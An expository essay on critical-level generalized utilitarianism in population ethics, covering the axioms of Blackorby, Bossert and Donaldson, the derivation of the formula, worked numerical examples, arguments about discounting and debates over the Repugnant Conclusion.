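# Critical-level generalized utilitarianism in the work of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson

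## The question, the rule and its terms

Critical-level generalized utilitarianism is a family of rules for ranking possible histories of the world in which different numbers of people live. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced it in 1984, and from the mid-1990s they developed and defended it with Walter Bossert. Their subject is population ethics, the study of how to value changes in who exists and how many people exist. They use the method of social choice theory, stating ethical requirements as axioms and then proving which rules satisfy them.

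Many policies change the size of a population, intentionally or not. In *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (1997), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson list child allowances, the education of young women, genetic screening and war among the things that affect how many people will live and who they will be. The philosopher John Broome points out in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996) that a tax system can do the same, because it affects how easily a couple can find a home, and so when they have children.

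Ordinary welfare economics has good tools for judging how a policy affects a fixed group of people. The least controversial is the Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. But someone who exists under one policy but not another has no level of well-being under the second, so there is no gain or loss to record. Economists often leave such people out. Broome observes that studies of the value of saving lives almost never count the children and grandchildren a rescued young person will later have. Leaving them out amounts to giving their lives a value of zero, which needs as much defence as any other value.

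A population principle is a rule that can compare populations of different sizes. Total (or classical) utilitarianism ranks histories by the sum of everyone's well-being. Average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. Economists have often favoured the average because they want people to be well off and don't care whether there are many of them, but Broome notes that an average can rise either because existing people become better off or because new people arrive who are better off than the existing average. The second way leads to odd results when the average is low. In an example from *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001), two people have well-being of 6 and −14, where negative numbers stand for lives not worth living. Their average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises it, so under average utilitarianism,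 creating someone whose life is bad can be an improvement. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) reports that population ethicists now reject averaging almost universally.

Total utilitarianism avoids that result but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. In his writings of 1976 to 1984, Parfit also suggested a way out, which was to measure each added life against a fixed level of well-being above zero. Blackorby and Donaldson derived a class of such rules from axioms in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984) and gave the class its name. Bossert had published his own papers on populations of variable size by 1990. The three men's joint work began to appear with *Intertemporal Population Ethics*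 (1995), which allows birth dates and lengths of life to vary as well as the number of people. They collected the results in a book in 2005.

### Lifetime utility and the neutral life

These rules rank complete histories of the world, from the remote past to the distant future. The approach is welfarist, which means that a history's goodness depends only on the well-being of the people who ever live in it. Freedom, for instance, matters only to the extent that it makes lives better. This restriction would be hard to accept if well-being meant pleasure alone. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) take well-being to include health, length of life, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. They do not equate it with what people prefer, since people can be irrational, altruistic or badly informed.

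Lifetime utility measures how good a person's whole life is for that person, rather than how good a single year or moment is. A neutral life is exactly as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences, which Broome describes as a life spent in a coma from beginning to end. By convention, a neutral life has a lifetime utility of zero. A life with utility above zero is worth living, and one with utility below zero is not.

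In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) distinguish a neutral life from never existing, since the two are easy to confuse. An existing person's life can be better or worse than an unconscious one. But someone who never exists has no interests, so in their view it makes no sense to say that a person gains by coming into existence, however good the life.

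Adding up lifetime utilities also assumes that a 4 in one life means the same as a 4 in another. A zero point common to everyone helps, but it leaves the size of the unit open. Blackorby and colleagues add a second fixed point, an "excellent" life, and set its utility at one for everybody. Two fixed points determine a scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. If differences within each life can be meaningfully compared, these two points are enough to make the numbers comparable between lives. The theorem takes as given which lives are equally excellent, but it is harder to say whether anyone can judge this in practice.

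### Four axioms

The critical level of a history is the lifetime utility at which adding one person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Neutrality concerns how good a life is for the person living it, whereas the critical level concerns how good it is to add that life to the world. Total utilitarianism sets the critical level equal to the neutral level, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson allow them to differ.

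Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson start from four basic axioms. One is anonymity, under which two histories with the same list of lifetime utilities are equally good, whoever the people are.

Strong Pareto applies when the same people live in two histories. If everyone is equally well off in both, the histories are equally good. If nobody is worse off in the first and at least one person is better off, the first is better. Since the same person could be born early in one history and late in the other, with the same lifetime utility in both, the axiom rules out discounting people's well-being because they live later.

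Together, anonymity and strong Pareto deal with what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government policy runs down a resource and also changes who meets whom, so that different people are born. There are as many of them as there would have been otherwise, but each has a worse life than their counterpart would have had. None of them can complain, because none would have existed under the other policy. Under anonymity, people's identities don't affect the ranking, so the two outcomes can be compared by their wellbeing levels alone. Strong Pareto then ranks the outcome with the lower levels as worse.

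Continuity rules out sudden jumps from better to worse as well-being changes gradually within a fixed population. It therefore excludes leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and turns to the next worst-off only to break a tie. Under leximin, the smallest loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to all the others.

The last of the four, the existence of critical levels, requires every history to have one. This excludes rules on which a larger population is always better, or always worse, whatever the lives are like. Given strong Pareto, no history can have two critical levels. If adding a person at 2 and adding a person at 3 both left the world as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good, but strong Pareto ranks the one with the person at 3 higher.

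These four axioms do not single out one rule, since both total and average utilitarianism satisfy them. Total utilitarianism has a critical level of zero in every history. Under average utilitarianism, the critical level is the average well-being of the existing population, so it varies between histories. A further axiom, existence independence, requires the ranking to be independent of both the existence and the well-being of people the choice does not affect. Only critical-level generalized utilitarian rules satisfy all five axioms, and each has a single critical level, α, for every history.

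### The formula

Take a history in which n people ever live, with lifetime utilities u₁ to uₙ. Its value is

[g(u₁) − g(α)] + [g(u₂) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)]

and one history is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high. The function g, the transformation, is continuous and increasing, with g(0) = 0.

When two histories have equal numbers of people, the rule compares their sums of g(u). The subtraction of g(α) comes from extending this comparison to histories with different numbers of people. Suppose one history has three people and the other has two. We can add an imaginary third person at the level α to the smaller history. By the definition of a critical level, this makes the history neither better nor worse, and the two sums can now be compared. Subtracting g(α) from all three terms on each side does not change the comparison. The imaginary person's term becomes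 g(α) − g(α), which is zero, so the formula has three terms for the larger history and two for the smaller. Blackorby and colleagues prove the general case in the same way.

The transformation g determines how much inequality matters. If g is the identity, so that g(u) = u, a unit of well-being counts the same whoever receives it, and the rule is critical-level utilitarianism. If g is strictly concave, each further unit counts for less the better off a person already is, which gives priority to the worse off. For example, if g(u) = 1 − 2⁻ᵘ, two people at 4 and 1 have a total well-being of 5 and a transformed sum of about 1.44. Two people at 2 each have a total of only 4 but a transformed sum of 1.5, so the rule ranks the equal pair higher. The critical level α does not affect this ranking, because both populations have two people and the rule therefore subtracts 2g(α) from each sum.

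The critical level α determines how good a life must be for its addition to count as an improvement. When α = 0, the term g(α) is zero and the rule reduces to the classical one (total utilitarianism, if g is also the identity). Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) isolate the effect of α in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, where a planner divides a fixed stock of one resource equally and chooses how many people there will be. The higher the critical level, the smaller the best population. For example, suppose the stock is 144 units, a life with x units has a lifetime utility of √x − 1, and g is the identity.

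| Rule | Best number of people | Units for each | Lifetime utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism (α = 0) | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Critical level α = 1 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Critical level α = 2 | 4 | 36 | 5 |
| Average utilitarianism | 1 | 144 | 11 |

Under the average rule, the best population is a single person, however large the stock is. The critical-level rules fall between the two extremes, at a point that depends entirely on α. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson recommend a value above zero, but the axioms don't fix the value, so anyone applying the rule has to choose one.

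The formula also ranks every pair of histories, however different their populations. Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga have since explored a version that does not. It keeps the critical-level sum but leaves two populations of different sizes unranked when the gap between their sums is too small, on the grounds that people who exist in one may have no counterparts in the other. Bossert and colleagues also concede that no population principle has emerged as clearly superior.

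### Ending a life and never starting one

Blackorby and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that, with a positive critical level, the rule recommends getting rid of people whose lives fall below that level, such as a person at 1 when the critical level is 2. They answer it with a small example in which α is 2 and g is the identity.

Suppose the critical level is 2 and two people are alive, one with a lifetime utility of 4 and the other with a lifetime utility of 1. The value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If the second person's life ended early and this lowered their lifetime utility to 0, the value would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. The second person would still count as part of the population, because the sum includes everyone who ever lives.

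If the second person does not exist yet, the question is whether to create someone who would have a lifetime utility of 1. The value is 4 − 2 = 2 without that person and 1 with them. Under the rule, it is therefore worse to create the life, and also worse to cut it short once it has begun. This ranking of the three outcomes holds for any increasing g, since any such g ranks 0 below 1 and 1 below the critical level, but it requires a positive α. Under total utilitarianism, the values are 5 for two full lives, 4 if the second life ends early and 4 if it never starts, so a death that brings a life down to neutrality is ranked equal to the life never beginning.

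The rule uses each person's utility over a whole life. Applying the same formula only to the people alive at a given moment would favour killing, since removing the person at 1 would raise the value from 1 to 2. The average rule has the same problem. Blackorby and colleagues point out that, when applied to a single period, it recommends painlessly killing anyone below the average, so long as nobody else is affected. Using lifetime utilities prevents this whenever an early death makes the life worse as a whole. If the remaining years would lower a person's lifetime utility, both the critical-level rule and total utilitarianism would count an earlier death as an improvement.

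The harder part of the example to justify is the refusal to create a person whose life would be worth living. Blackorby and colleagues say that a person who exists has full moral standing, while one who never exists cannot gain or lose anything. This is a reason to deny that people benefit from being created, but not a reason to call the world worse for containing them. The critical-level rule also conflicts with the common intuition, from which Broome starts, that adding people with good lives is in itself neither good nor bad. Under the rule, adding a life is neutral only at the critical level, a gain above it and a loss below it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson set that level above zero to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

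## A family's choice and the long dead: why unaffected people should not count

The existence independence axiom excludes averaging and leaves only the critical-level family. Blackorby and colleagues motivate it with a family's choice, adapted from Parfit. A single parent has a disabled child whose lifetime utility will be zero unless the family devotes extra resources to the child. In history x it does so, and the parent has a lifetime utility of 6 and the child 5. In history y the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child instead. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and whose lifetime utility is the same in both histories.

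| Lifetime utility of | History x | History y |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6 | 6 |
| First child | 5 | 0 |
| Second child | never born | 6 |
| Euclid | any level | the same level |

Many people think x is better, but total utilitarianism ranks y higher because the family's total is 12 in y and 11 in x. Giving priority to the worse off does not change this ranking. The first child contributes g(0) = 0 in y, so y ranks higher if g(6) in y exceeds g(5) in x, which it does for any increasing g.

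Under average utilitarianism the answer depends on Euclid. If his lifetime utility was 4, the average is 5 in x and 4 in y, so x is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and y is better. The ranking switches at −8. To apply the rule, the parent would have to find out how well a Greek mathematician's life went more than two thousand years ago. Leaving him out doesn't solve the problem, because the averages for the family alone are 5.5 and 4, which gives the wrong answer if his life was bad enough. (The 2001 working paper misprints these two figures as 3.7 and 3, the averages with Euclid at zero.)

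Under the critical-level rule with g(u) = u, Euclid adds his utility minus α to both histories, so he cannot affect the ranking. In y, the second child adds 6 − α and the first child loses 5, so x is better exactly when α is greater than 1. With α = 2, the family's values are 7 for x and 6 for y. If g is strictly concave, a lower critical level is enough, since x is better whenever g(α) exceeds g(6) − g(5). For g(u) = 1 − 2⁻ᵘ, any α above about 0.02 is enough.

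The case supports ignoring Euclid more strongly than it supports any particular value of α. People who favour x may do so because the first child exists either way and has a claim on the parent. The critical-level rule takes no account of such claims and ranks x higher only because a new life's utility must exceed α to count as a gain.

### How much independence to ask for

A person is unaffected by a choice between two histories if they live in both and are equally well off in both. Blackorby and colleagues distinguish three requirements about such people. Same-number independence requires that their utilities not influence the ranking of two histories with equal numbers of people. Utility independence extends this to histories with different numbers. Existence independence also requires that the ranking not depend on whether the unaffected people exist at all.

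Even with utility independence, the family's choice could oddly depend on how many people lived in the past. For example, a rule could set the critical level at 0 for populations of up to three people and at 9 for larger ones. If Euclid is the only dead person counted, y is better than x by one unit, whatever his utility was. If historians then discovered that he had a twin brother with the same lifetime utility, x would be better by eight units.

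The main argument for existence independence uses the example of a lost colony. A small group leaves Earth on a spaceship, drifts for several generations and settles on a planet of a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and nothing either group does affects the other any longer. When the colonists face an important decision, it seems they should be able to rank their options by considering only themselves. Existence independence allows this. Average utilitarianism would require them to know how many people live on Earth and how well off those people are.

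Blackorby and colleagues also give a practical argument. Information about the long dead, or about people in the far future whom a decision will not affect, is very hard to get, and a rule that satisfies existence independence can be applied without it. But this shows only that other rules would be hard to use. They acknowledge that someone could defend utility independence instead, by arguing that the total number of people who ever live matters morally in itself. On that view, the number of ancient Greeks would matter to the family's choice, even though their well-being would not.

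### From independence to the formula

Existence independence implies that every history has the same critical level. Suppose one history contains only Euclid, at 4, and adding a person at 2 would make it neither better nor worse. Then (4, 2) is as good as (4). If we add the parent and first child from x to both sides, they are unaffected, so (6, 5, 4, 2) is as good as (6, 5, 4). Euclid is unaffected too, so by the axiom we can also remove him from both sides. Then (6, 5, 2) is as good as (6, 5), so 2 is also the critical level for the family.

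Blackorby and colleagues prove in their 1999 chapter that the same steps work for any two histories. We therefore need to assume only that one history has a critical level, because independence then gives all the others the same level. Averaging violates independence. Its critical level for Euclid alone is 4, so (4, 4) is as good as (4). But once the parent and child are added to both sides, averaging ranks (6, 5, 4, 4) below (6, 5, 4), because the averages are 4.75 and 5.

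We next rank histories with equal numbers of people. With three or more people, independence means that we can judge what happens to any group without looking at the rest. These groups overlap. For instance, the child belongs to one group with the parent and another with Euclid. A 1968 theorem by the economist Terence Gorman shows that a continuous ranking with this property must come from a sum with one term for each person. Strong Pareto makes each term increase with that person's utility, and anonymity lets us use the same function g for everyone. With only two people, independence would add nothing, because strong Pareto already implies it.

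So far, g could be different for each population size. But adding the same three unaffected people to two histories of five people cannot change how the histories rank, so the function for eight people must rank the expanded histories as the function for five ranks the originals. We can therefore use the same g for every size. Adding a constant to g does not affect comparisons between populations of the same size, so we can set g(0) = 0.

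To get from there to the critical-level formula, we add imaginary people at α to the smaller history. For the family, we compare (6, 5, α) with (6, 0, 6). History x is better if g(6) + g(5) + g(α) is greater than 2g(6), which is the condition found above. If both histories have fewer than three people, we first add people at α to each until each has three.

The proof does not determine the shape of g. A further axiom, incremental equity, does so by requiring that an extra unit of utility be equally good whoever receives it. Moving a unit from one person to another is then neither good nor bad, so all distributions of the same total among the same number of people are equally good, and g can be the identity. Anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off has to reject incremental equity but can keep the other axioms.

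### Requiring independence only for the dead

The decision-makers cannot affect Euclid or the people of Earth. Existence independence also covers many people they could affect, such as the family's next-door neighbour, whose lifetime utility is the same in x and y. In their 1995 article, Blackorby and colleagues derive the critical-level formula using a weaker axiom.

In the 1995 model, each history specifies people's birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime utilities. The evaluation cannot leave out the past completely, because the lifetime utility of a woman of sixty depends on her first sixty years as well as on whether she lives another ten. But this gives no reason to count people whose lives are already over. Independence of the utilities of the dead requires that a ranking made at a given date not depend on people who have already died, provided that they had the same birth date,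 length of life and lifetime utility in both histories.

This axiom looks much less demanding. In Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's formal version, it applies only at a date when everyone born so far has died and everyone else is yet to be born. They point out in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (2005) that the axiom therefore imposes no restriction on its own if generations always overlap.

Together with strong Pareto, the weaker axiom also applies to unaffected people who are still alive. Suppose the neighbour has a lifetime utility of 7 in both x and y. Under strong Pareto, it doesn't matter when people live, so we can move the neighbour's life to the first period of history and the family's lives to the second without making x or y better or worse. In the second period the neighbour is dead, so by the weaker axiom he cannot affect the ranking. Moving everyone back to their original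 dates leaves both histories as good as before, so he cannot affect the original ranking either.

The 1999 chapter proves this step for a fixed population. The 2005 paper also proves a fixed-population version of the full result, in which the axioms lead to a sum of g(u) over everyone, where u is a person's lifetime utility. The 1995 article applies the approach to populations of different sizes, where the critical level also appears.

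The argument is a problem for people who think inequality is bad in itself. If they care about inequality between lifetimes whenever those lifetimes occur, they have to count Euclid, since his utility affects how unequal the whole of history is. They can avoid this by caring only about inequality between contemporaries. But then moving the neighbour to the distant past removes an inequality they care about without changing anyone's lifetime utility, so they must reject that step of the argument, and with it the view that only lifetime utilities matter.

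### Discounting by date of birth

An example shows why strong Pareto rules out discounting. Suppose a rule halves the weight of a life for each period that birth is delayed. A person born in the second period with a lifetime utility of 10 counts for 5. If the same person were born in the first period with a lifetime utility of 9, they would count for 9. The rule therefore ranks the earlier birth higher, although the person is worse off and nobody else gains. Blackorby and colleagues show that any continuous rule that is sensitive to birth dates has this defect. If such a rule ranks one birth date above another at the same utility, continuity ensures that it still does so when the person born on the higher-ranked date has slightly less utility.

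Economic models still often use such weights. Blackorby and colleagues do not endorse these weights, but they work out which axioms would lead to them. First they weaken strong Pareto so that it applies only when everyone's birth date is the same in both histories. This allows g to depend on the date of birth. They then add stationarity, which requires a ranking to stay the same if everyone is born the same number of periods later. The result is geometric discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies a person's weight by the same factor.

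One argument for discounting is that, without it, the total over an infinite future may not be finite. Blackorby and colleagues answer that the universe will not last forever. Another argument is that, without discounting, people alive now might have to make very large sacrifices because so many others could benefit later. Blackorby and colleagues use an example with three people, born one after another, to show that discounting does not necessarily protect those alive now. In the example, the discount factor is 1/2 and g is the identity.

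| History | First person | Second person | Third person | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 28 | 4 | 44 | 76 | 41 |
| Equal | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 42 |

Compared with the equal history, the unequal one gives the first person 28 instead of 24, the second person 20 less and the third person 20 more. Without discounting, the gains outweigh the loss, so the unequal history is better. Discounting reduces the second person's loss to 10 and the third person's gain to 5, so the loss outweighs the gains and the equal history is better.

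A single example cannot show how often this happens, and in many cases discounting would reduce the burden on people alive now. Blackorby and colleagues think it is better to limit that burden by ranking outcomes with equal treatment of all generations and adding a separate constraint that guarantees the present generation a minimum level of well-being. People alive now would have no duty to make sacrifices that took them below that minimum, even though those sacrifices would make the world better.

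These arguments assume that the same person could be born at different times. One might object that nobody could have been born centuries earlier. Blackorby and colleagues reply that pregnancies vary in length, so a birth date can shift by months, which is enough for their results. A shift of months is certainly enough to create a problem for discounting, since weights that fall steadily over time also fall over a few months.

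A stricter objection is that a child born even slightly later would be a different person. For populations whose size can vary, Blackorby and colleagues answer this by replacing strong Pareto and anonymity with a single axiom. It applies Pareto comparisons to any two histories with equal numbers of people, whoever those people are. If the two lists of lifetime utilities differ only in order, the histories are equally good. The argument then doesn't require anyone to have two possible birth dates, because an ancient stranger with a utility of 7 can take the neighbour's place. But this weakens the case against discounting, which no longer rests on a change that harms someone and benefits nobody, since no single person is worse off. A defender of discounting can reject the combined axiom as simply assuming that dates do not matter.

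### Other routes to the same formula

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, later showed that the formula does not depend on assuming existence independence in full. They require it only for people at the extremes. The ranking of two populations must not depend on an unaffected person who is at least as badly off as everyone else in both, whether or not the populations are the same size. If they are the same size, the ranking must also not depend on an unaffected person who is at least as well off as everyone else. For people in between, they assume only same-number independence.

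Even these weaker requirements rule out averaging in the family's case. With a lifetime utility of −10, Euclid is the worst-off person in both histories, so removing him should not reverse the ranking, but under averaging it does. If his utility is 4, he is neither the best off nor the worst off in y, so the requirements do not apply to him directly.

Spears and Stefánsson also assume less about the critical level. They require only that, for some population size, there is a level at or above zero at which adding a person is neutral whenever nobody in the existing population is above that level. To extend this to better-off populations, they add enough very badly off people to both histories to bring each history's equivalent equal level (the utility that would make the history just as good if everyone had it) below the critical level. The formula then applies. The added people contribute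 equally to both sides, and the axiom allows removing them because they are the worst off.

In a 1997 study, Blackorby and colleagues instead consider a planner who divides a fixed resource equally. They assume that multiplying the resource by any factor multiplies the best population by the same factor. In the earlier example with 144 units and a critical level of 1, the best population was nine people, so with 288 units it would be 18. Under averaging it would still be one. Together with some technical conditions, the proportionality assumption implies that a critical-level generalized utilitarian ranking can account for the planner's choices. The derivation treats population size as continuous and covers only equal distributions, so it doesn't show how to compare unequal lives.

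Other derivations begin with choices under risk, where people may or may not come to exist. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, extended the rule to such cases by taking the expected value of the critical-level sum. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, give three new derivations of this expected-value rule. One uses an axiom about who should have the higher chance of existing. Suppose one possible person would have a lifetime utility of 2 and another would have 1, and one can have a 1/2 chance of existing while the other has a 1/4 chance. Under the axiom, the person who would have the better life should get the 1/2 chance.

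Some egalitarian rules violate this axiom. Spears and Zuber describe a case with a third possible person, who would have a utility of 1 and whose prospects are the same either way. If the extra chance goes to the person at 2, that person and the third person might both exist, with unequal utilities. An egalitarian rule based on the work of the economist Marc Fleurbaey therefore gives the extra chance to the person at 1. The expected critical-level rule gives it to the person at 2, whatever the critical level, because the expected number of people is the same either way.

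Another of their derivations again requires independence, but only of people who are certain to exist and whose utility involves no risk. A rule that uses the expected product of the transformed utilities of everyone who exists can also satisfy this condition. Spears and Zuber exclude that rule by requiring neutrality towards risk in the number of people when everyone would be equally well off, so that ten billion lives at a given level are as good as an even chance of five billion or fifteen billion lives at that level. Average utilitarianism is neutral in this way too, but it violates the independence condition. Given the basic axioms, only the expected critical-level rules meet both requirements.

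## A huge population of lives barely worth living: what a positive critical level does

In the family's choice, the one-child history ranks higher under any critical level above 1, but that result rests on an intuition about a single case. The main argument for a positive critical level is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit stated in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for a population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives.

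Blackorby and colleagues use a slightly stronger definition. A rule leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if, for any number of people at any positive utility level, however high, and for any lower positive level, however close to zero, some larger number of people at the lower level would be better. Their axiom, avoidance of the repugnant conclusion, requires that for at least one combination of population size, high level and lower positive level, no larger population at the lower level is better.

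For example, suppose g(u) = u, and compare ten people at utility 100 with a crowd of people at utility 2. Under total utilitarianism the ten have a total value of 1,000, so any crowd of more than 500 is better. With a critical level of α = 10, the ten have a value of 10 × (100 − 10) = 900, while each member of the crowd contributes 2 − 10 = −8. Adding people to the crowd lowers its value, so no crowd at utility 2 can be better than the ten.

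Giving priority to the worse off does not help if α stays at zero. With g(u) = 1 − 2⁻ᵘ, the ten score just under 10 and fourteen people at 2 score 10.5, so the crowd is better. This g is extreme, because it gives almost no weight to gains above the first few units, but a crowd of 500 is enough under any strictly concave g. With a critical level of 10, the crowd is never better, whatever the shape of g, because g(2) is less than g(10).

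### From Pareto plus to the Repugnant Conclusion

Many other rules have the same problem. In 1978 the philosopher Richard Sikora proposed an axiom now known as Pareto plus, on which adding a person whose life is above neutrality, without affecting anyone else, is always an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues prove that this axiom leads to the Repugnant Conclusion under any same-number generalized utilitarian rule. Such a rule ranks populations of equal size by their sums of g(u) but can compare populations of different sizes in any way. Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism are examples.

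With g(u) = u, the proof takes two steps. The first adds 981 people at 1 to the ten people at 100, whose utilities stay the same. This is an improvement by Pareto plus, and it results in 991 people with a total utility of 1,000 + 981 = 1,981. The second step changes everyone's utility to 2, which raises the total to 1,982. This is also an improvement, because the number of people is the same and the total is higher. So 991 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100.

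The second step costs the ten people 98 units each, or 980 in all, and gives each of the others one unit, so 981 is the smallest number that works. If the added people started barely above zero, each would gain almost two units and 491 of them would be enough. In general, for n people at a level ξ, a crowd at ε and added people at a still lower positive level δ, the number added must exceed

n × [g(ξ) − g(ε)] / [g(ε) − g(δ)].

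Because g is increasing, this is always a finite positive number, and we can always add more people than that.

Blackorby and colleagues also prove a version that does not rely on sums of g(u). It assumes only that an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total, and that raising everyone from one equal level to a higher one is an improvement. We can then divide the 1,981 units equally, which gives each person just under 2, and raise everyone to 2.

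The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule, geometrism, that keeps Pareto plus and escapes this proof by favouring inequality. It gives the best-off person full weight and multiplies the weight by a constant fraction for each person further down. If the fraction is one half, a crowd at 2 cannot score more than 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4, while the ten at 100 score almost 200. But a pair at 3 and 1 scores 3.5, and a pair at 2 and 2 scores only 3. The rule therefore ranks the unequal pair higher, although both pairs have the same total.

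### Why the critical level must be positive

If every history has a critical level and strong Pareto holds, Pareto plus is true exactly when no critical level is positive. Suppose some history had a critical level of 10. Adding a person at 10 would leave it equally good, so adding a person at 5 would make it worse, which violates Pareto plus. If all critical levels are zero or below, anyone whose life is above neutrality is also above the critical level, so adding them is an improvement.

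A same-number generalized utilitarian rule with critical levels can therefore avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if at least one of those levels is positive. A positive level is not sufficient, however. Under some rules proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, the critical level is a fixed fraction of the population's average utility, and Blackorby and colleagues report that all of these rules still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the fraction is one half, the critical level is 50 for the ten people at 100 but 1 for a crowd at 2. A crowd of about 26,000 at 2 is then better than the ten.

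Existence independence excludes such rules because it requires the same critical level, α, for every history, and α must then be positive. Any positive α is also sufficient, since adding people with utility below α lowers a history's value, and a population made up of such people can never be better than one whose members are all above α. Adding the avoidance axiom to the axioms that characterize the critical-level family therefore leaves exactly the rules with positive α.

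### Is it ever bad to add a good life?

Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus because it treats a person's creation like a gain to someone who already exists, which conflicts with their view that people who never exist have no interests. In their 2001 paper, they conclude from this view that people who say they are glad to have been born can value their lives but cannot mean that existing is better for them than never existing.

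Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson replace Pareto plus with the negative expansion principle, under which adding a person whose life is below neutrality always makes a history worse if no one else is affected. If every history has a critical level and strong Pareto holds, this is equivalent to requiring that no critical level be negative. The principle rules out average utilitarianism but is compatible with any fixed critical level α of zero or more. Combining it with Pareto plus and the axioms for the critical-level family would force α to be zero.

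But the argument about interests doesn't settle the matter. If nobody gains by coming into existence with a good life, then nobody loses by coming into existence with a bad one, so the negative expansion principle can't rest on the interests of the person created either. The principle has to be a judgement about how good the world is. Someone who accepts Pareto plus can defend it the same way, by holding that additional lives worth living make a world better, whether or not anyone benefits from being created.

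The first step of the proof shows the case against a positive critical level. With α = 10, adding the 981 people at 1 lowers the value from 900 to −7,929. The rule ranks the result as much worse, even though none of the original ten is worse off and all of the new people have lives worth living. It ranks the second step as an improvement, since that step raises the value to −7,928.

Treating the added lives as neutral would not avoid the problem. Parfit's weaker principle of mere addition requires only that adding a life above neutrality not make things worse. If the first step leaves the world no worse and the second improves it, the population of 991 people at 2 is still better than the population of ten at 100. Anyone who accepts the second step and wants a complete ranking must therefore accept either that the larger population is better or that adding the 981 people makes the world worse.

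Some philosophers accept that the huge population is better. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hold that a life with even a little positive well-being has social value, so a rule that denies this is unacceptable. Tännsjö and Broome also suggest that our intuitions are unreliable here because we cannot grasp how much good many billions of such lives contain. This reply is weaker for small cases, such as ten people against 501, where the numbers are easy to grasp, but in those cases it is also less obvious that preferring the larger group is repugnant.

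### Lives just above the critical level

With a positive critical level, a larger population can make up for lower well-being only if its members' lives are above that level. If α = 10, a person at 11 adds 1 to the total, so 901 people at 11 have a total of 901 and are better than the ten people at 100, whose total is 900. At 10.1, it takes 9,001 people. However slightly the lives exceed α, a large enough population of them is better than the ten.

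Priority for the worse off reduces the number of people at utility level 11 needed to be better than ten people at 100. With α = 10, 900 or fewer are enough for any strictly concave g, and twenty are enough when g(u) = 1 − 2⁻ᵘ.

Whether this result is repugnant depends on what a life at 11 is like. If it is a decent life with some hardship, preferring 901 such lives to ten excellent ones may be acceptable, and a defender can say that α should be high enough to make this preference acceptable. Broome also defends a critical-level rule, but Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, report that he measures well-being from the critical level, so that α is the zero of his scale, and interprets his rule as leading to the Repugnant Conclusion. He finds this unintuitive but acceptable.

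### Should avoiding the conclusion decide between theories?

Spears and Budolfson argue that we should not choose between theories by whether they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because every plausible rule leads to some version of it. The usual definition compares two populations as if nobody else ever lived. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. They extend the definition to cases in which the same unaffected people exist alongside either population.

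Under this wider definition, average utilitarianism no longer avoids the conclusion. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people live at −10 whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people barely above zero. The averages are −0.5 and about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000, while total utilitarianism favours adding the ten. Their main theorem shows that, for a suitable unaffected population, both rules and many others can favour adding a large enough crowd of people barely above neutrality, even if many terrible lives are added too.

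That theorem does not apply to critical-level rules with a positive α, because it assumes that a rule satisfies at least one of two conditions, and these rules satisfy neither. One condition is that, if everyone within each population is equally well off and has a life above neutrality, a population that is both larger and better off is better. With α = 10, a hundred people at 3 score −700 and ten people at 2 score −80, so these rules rank the smaller, worse-off population as better. Spears and Budolfson consider this at least as repugnant as Parfit's case.

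To cover these rules too, they widen the definition again, so that tiny benefits can go to existing people as well as to new ones. Suppose we can either create ten people at 100, or create ten people at −100 and give each of 200,001 existing people an extra 0.01 units of utility. Creating the worse lives instead of the better ones lowers total utility by 2,000 units, and the small benefits add slightly more than 2,000. If g(u) = u, every critical-level rule ranks the second option higher. The value of α makes no difference, because both options have the same number of people. Spears and Budolfson conclude that if all plausible rules have such implications, an implication of this kind cannot disqualify a rule. They quote a 2021 statement in which 29 economists and philosophers, including Broome, agreed that an adequate theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

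Defenders of a positive critical level have a good answer to the first extension. Critical-level rules satisfy existence independence, so if α = 10, no past population, however large or badly off, can make a crowd at 2 better than the ten at 100. Spears and Budolfson acknowledge that the original and extended definitions are equivalent under this axiom. Their examples with unaffected people are therefore objections to averaging but not to critical-level rules.

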